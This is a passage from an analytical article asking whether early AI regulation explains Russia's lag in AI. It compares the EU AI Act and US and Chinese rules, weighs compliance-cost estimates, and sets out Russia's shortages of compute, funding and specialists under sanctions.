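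At the September 29 summit, Krainov agreed with Sberbank's German Gref that present conditions make it very hard to develop Russian AI, according to BFM.ru. He also complained there about unequal access to computing power, the one obstacle he has named since the law took effect. The discarded March bill, though heavier, offered approved data centres cheaper electricity, free connection to the grid and tax relief, all of which the June rewrite removed. Cheap power does not supply chips, but these measures would have helped with access to computing power.

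In late November the Ministry of Digital Development produced a set of rules for AI development. An expert told BFM.ru that they could hold back Russian models by creating many bureaucratic obstacles for companies. No estimate of the rules' cost has turned up, and the warning of 20–40% doesn't apply to them because it concerned requirements that the government has since dropped. Krainov has no recorded comment on these rules either.

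The March bill may still be under consideration, since Firm.One listed it among the federal laws in preparation nine days after the Duma's vote. If the ministry brings it back, compulsory labelling and developers' liability could return alongside the 2026 law.

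## Do foreign rules and Russia's own lag bear out his argument?

If early regulation makes a country fall behind in AI, countries with heavy rules should do worse than similar countries with light ones. No comment by Krainov on the EU AI Act, or on American or Chinese AI rules, has been found. His June 2026 forecast compared Google with Anthropic, but both companies work under the same national laws.

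Alexander Vedyakhin, deputy head of Sberbank, told Reuters in December 2024 that the EU and China were both putting too many obstacles in the way of AI developers, and that this gave Russia an advantage. Brussels Signal's *EU overregulation gives edge to Russian AI, Moscow bank boss says* quotes him as saying that in Russia "people are not punished for experimenting". That was generous, since prosecutors had summoned people from Sberbank after its image generator got the Russian flag wrong. But his claim about foreign rules can be checked separately for Europe and China.

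### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to how much harm a system could do. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which Russian law calls foundation models.

| Category | Examples | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school | Prohibition | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data; the most powerful also need safety tests and incident reports | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
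| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people they are dealing with AI, label synthetic content | August 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Hiring, credit scoring, policing | Risk management, checks on training data, logs, human oversight | Originally August 2026, with a delay agreed |
| Everything else | Spam filters, most games | No specific duties | – |

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

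The European Commission proposed the delay for high-risk systems in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had called for a longer, two-year pause in an open letter.

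The Act's history supports part of the case against early rules. The Commission published its first draft in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add those duties during the negotiations. The high-risk duties later ran into trouble because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready.

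But the EU found both problems before the affected duties began. Companies had probably wasted some of the money they spent preparing, but nobody had paid a fine under a poorly targeted rule. A long gap between passing a law and enforcing it gives a legislature some of the benefits of waiting. However, the high-risk duties include checking training data for bias, which addresses the hidden discrimination that Krainov described in 2021. The delay means that people rejected by a hiring system will wait longer for that protection.

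### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal AI law. It relies on voluntary commitments by companies, existing law and a growing number of state laws. A California law passed in 2025 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

China has stricter controls on what AI produces. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-made content visibly and in the file's metadata.

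A Chinese technical standard from 2024 shows how such a system can deal with the problem Yandex had with Alisa. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. They also need two smaller sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one and no more than 5% in the other, which includes questions on China's political system and history. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question. The thresholds also allow some unacceptable answers, which matters if, as Krainov said of Alisa, the answers are partly random. This is censorship, but it is more predictable than what Yandex faced in 2024.

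China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China. They exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to that public, so a laboratory can train and experiment before most of the content rules apply. This may be one reason the rules have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download.

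Vedyakhin's claim about China has therefore held up badly. By July 2026 he was discussing the risk of Russia losing access to advanced Chinese models and recommending a "sovereign AI stack" in response, according to the Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026). If Chinese regulation had given Russia an advantage, losing Chinese models would hardly be a strategic problem. Chinese developers have stayed ahead of Russia despite heavy regulation, though they might have done even better with less of it.

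### What regulation costs

Most figures for the cost of the EU AI Act are forecasts. Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission in 2021 that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, used their work to estimate that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. He also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

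Renda and two co-authors objected that the 17% applied only to companies starting with no suitable controls, and only to their high-risk systems. The Commission expected such systems to make up 5–15% of all AI applications. If a tenth of AI spending goes on high-risk systems, an extra 17% on that tenth adds 1.7% to the total. The two sides mainly disagreed about how much of the economy the law would affect, which nobody can measure until the high-risk duties begin.

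The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. They considered the missing launches a serious loss because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed.

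This study is the best evidence here that a broad technology law can slow developers down. It can't be used to estimate the effect of AI rules, because the GDPR covers almost any app that handles personal data, while the AI Act leaves most AI systems unregulated. The study also measured users' loss of choice without measuring any gain in privacy.

Bans can have smaller effects than developers fear. In spring 2023 OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the data protection authority intervened. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the work of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round the block rose. Some Russians have adapted similarly, using VPNs to reach foreign chatbots. However, a ban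 of a few weeks provides little evidence about the effect on investment, because investors plan years ahead.

### Why Europe proves little by itself

Europe has stricter AI rules than the United States and fewer leading AI companies, but that does not show that the rules caused the gap. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. None of the AI Act's duties applied until February 2025, so compliance cannot explain a gap that already existed. The prospect of the law may have deterred investors, but the United Kingdom, which had left the EU and had no comparable law, still attracted only about a twenty-fourth of the American sum.

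Europe and the United States also differ greatly in other ways. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that industrial electricity cost EU companies two to three times as much as it cost their American competitors, which makes data centres more expensive to run. European start-ups have less venture capital to draw on, and many of the region's best researchers leave for American salaries. Comparing the two continents therefore cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act. A researcher would need to compare companies that the Act covers with similar ones that it does not, before and after a duty takes effect.

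### What is holding Russia back

Krainov attributed Russia's lag to unequal access to compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Participants at the September 2026 security summit where he spoke agreed that Russia was already behind the United States and China. They expected a lack of computing power to widen the gap, according to BFM.ru.

A few days earlier, Sberbank's head, German Gref, had said that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that Chinese models were about as far behind American ones, according to Computerra's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026). He thought that progress depends largely on how many experiments a developer can run in parallel. If each experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week, for example, a laboratory with 10,000 chips can test fifty designs in five weeks, while one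 with 2,000 can test ten.

Gref considered Russian developers equal to the Chinese in other respects. That view suits a company that wants more chips, and the six-month figure may understate the lag. Almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). If a Russian company adapts a Chinese model, part of the lag is the time the adaptation takes, so the lag does not show how long the company would need to build an equally good model itself.

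Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, said that making models bigger runs into limits and that how people use them matters much more, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported. If he is right, a shortage of chips hurts Russia less than Gref and Krainov think. But rules on where banks or hospitals may use AI would then matter more, so Oreshkin's view supports the case against heavy regulation more than Krainov's does.

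Funding is also short. In September 2026 Valery Stromov told BFM.ru that investment in Yandex's Alisa AI was 20–30 times lower than at Western competitors, and that this forced the team to find creative solutions. That month Tigran Khudaverdyan, a member of Yandex's management board, warned that Russia could fall "catastrophically" behind in developing AI despite having the necessary skills, according to The Moscow Times.

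Sanctions explain part of the compute shortage. Vedyakhin said in 2024 that they aimed to limit Russia's computing power, and that Sberbank was trying to compensate with talented scientists and engineers. Yandex's three best-known supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, entered the Top500 world ranking in November 2021, three months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought much tighter export controls. In October 2026 CNews reported that Yandex was moving its supercomputers to new sites after drone attacks, though the company said the machines were undamaged.

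Russia has also lost many of the people Vedyakhin was relying on. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) attributes the widening gap to the war, sanctions and the emigration of huge numbers of specialists. His example is Nebius, a company in the Netherlands set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, which signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won the contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to access its data.

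This makes regulation a cause of Russia's lag, but the regulation is the state's power over data, which existed before the 2026 AI law. Postponing AI rules would not make Microsoft trust a data centre in Moscow. Kiselev goes further and argues that countries where a small circle holds all the power are bound to stagnate technologically, a theory that is hard to reconcile with China. His narrower point, that founders prefer places where courts protect their property, fits the Russian evidence better.

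### How much could lighter rules change?

In August 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development drafted a decree on AI safety and estimated its cost to developers and the owners of AI services. The headline of CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) put the cost at 3 billion, presumably roubles, which is about $36 million at the late-September exchange rate. If an advanced AI chip costs $30,000, that would buy about 1,200 chips, before counting the building and the electricity. The largest American training clusters have more than 100,000. Scrapping the decree would therefore do little about the shortage Krainov described, even if the whole sum went on chips and sanctions allowed the purchase.

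The ministry has a reason to keep its estimate low, and compliance costs do not include the harm that rules can cause by delaying products or, as with Alisa, leading a company to switch off functions.

Rules that deny developers what they need to build a model can cost them far more than paperwork does. T-Bank built its models on Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, the bank says that building on existing models saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. For a company in T-Bank's position, being allowed to build national models on foreign ones could be worth more than the removal of all the safety duties the government dropped from the March bill. But this helps only while Chinese developers keep publishing their models, and no Russian law can make them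 do so.
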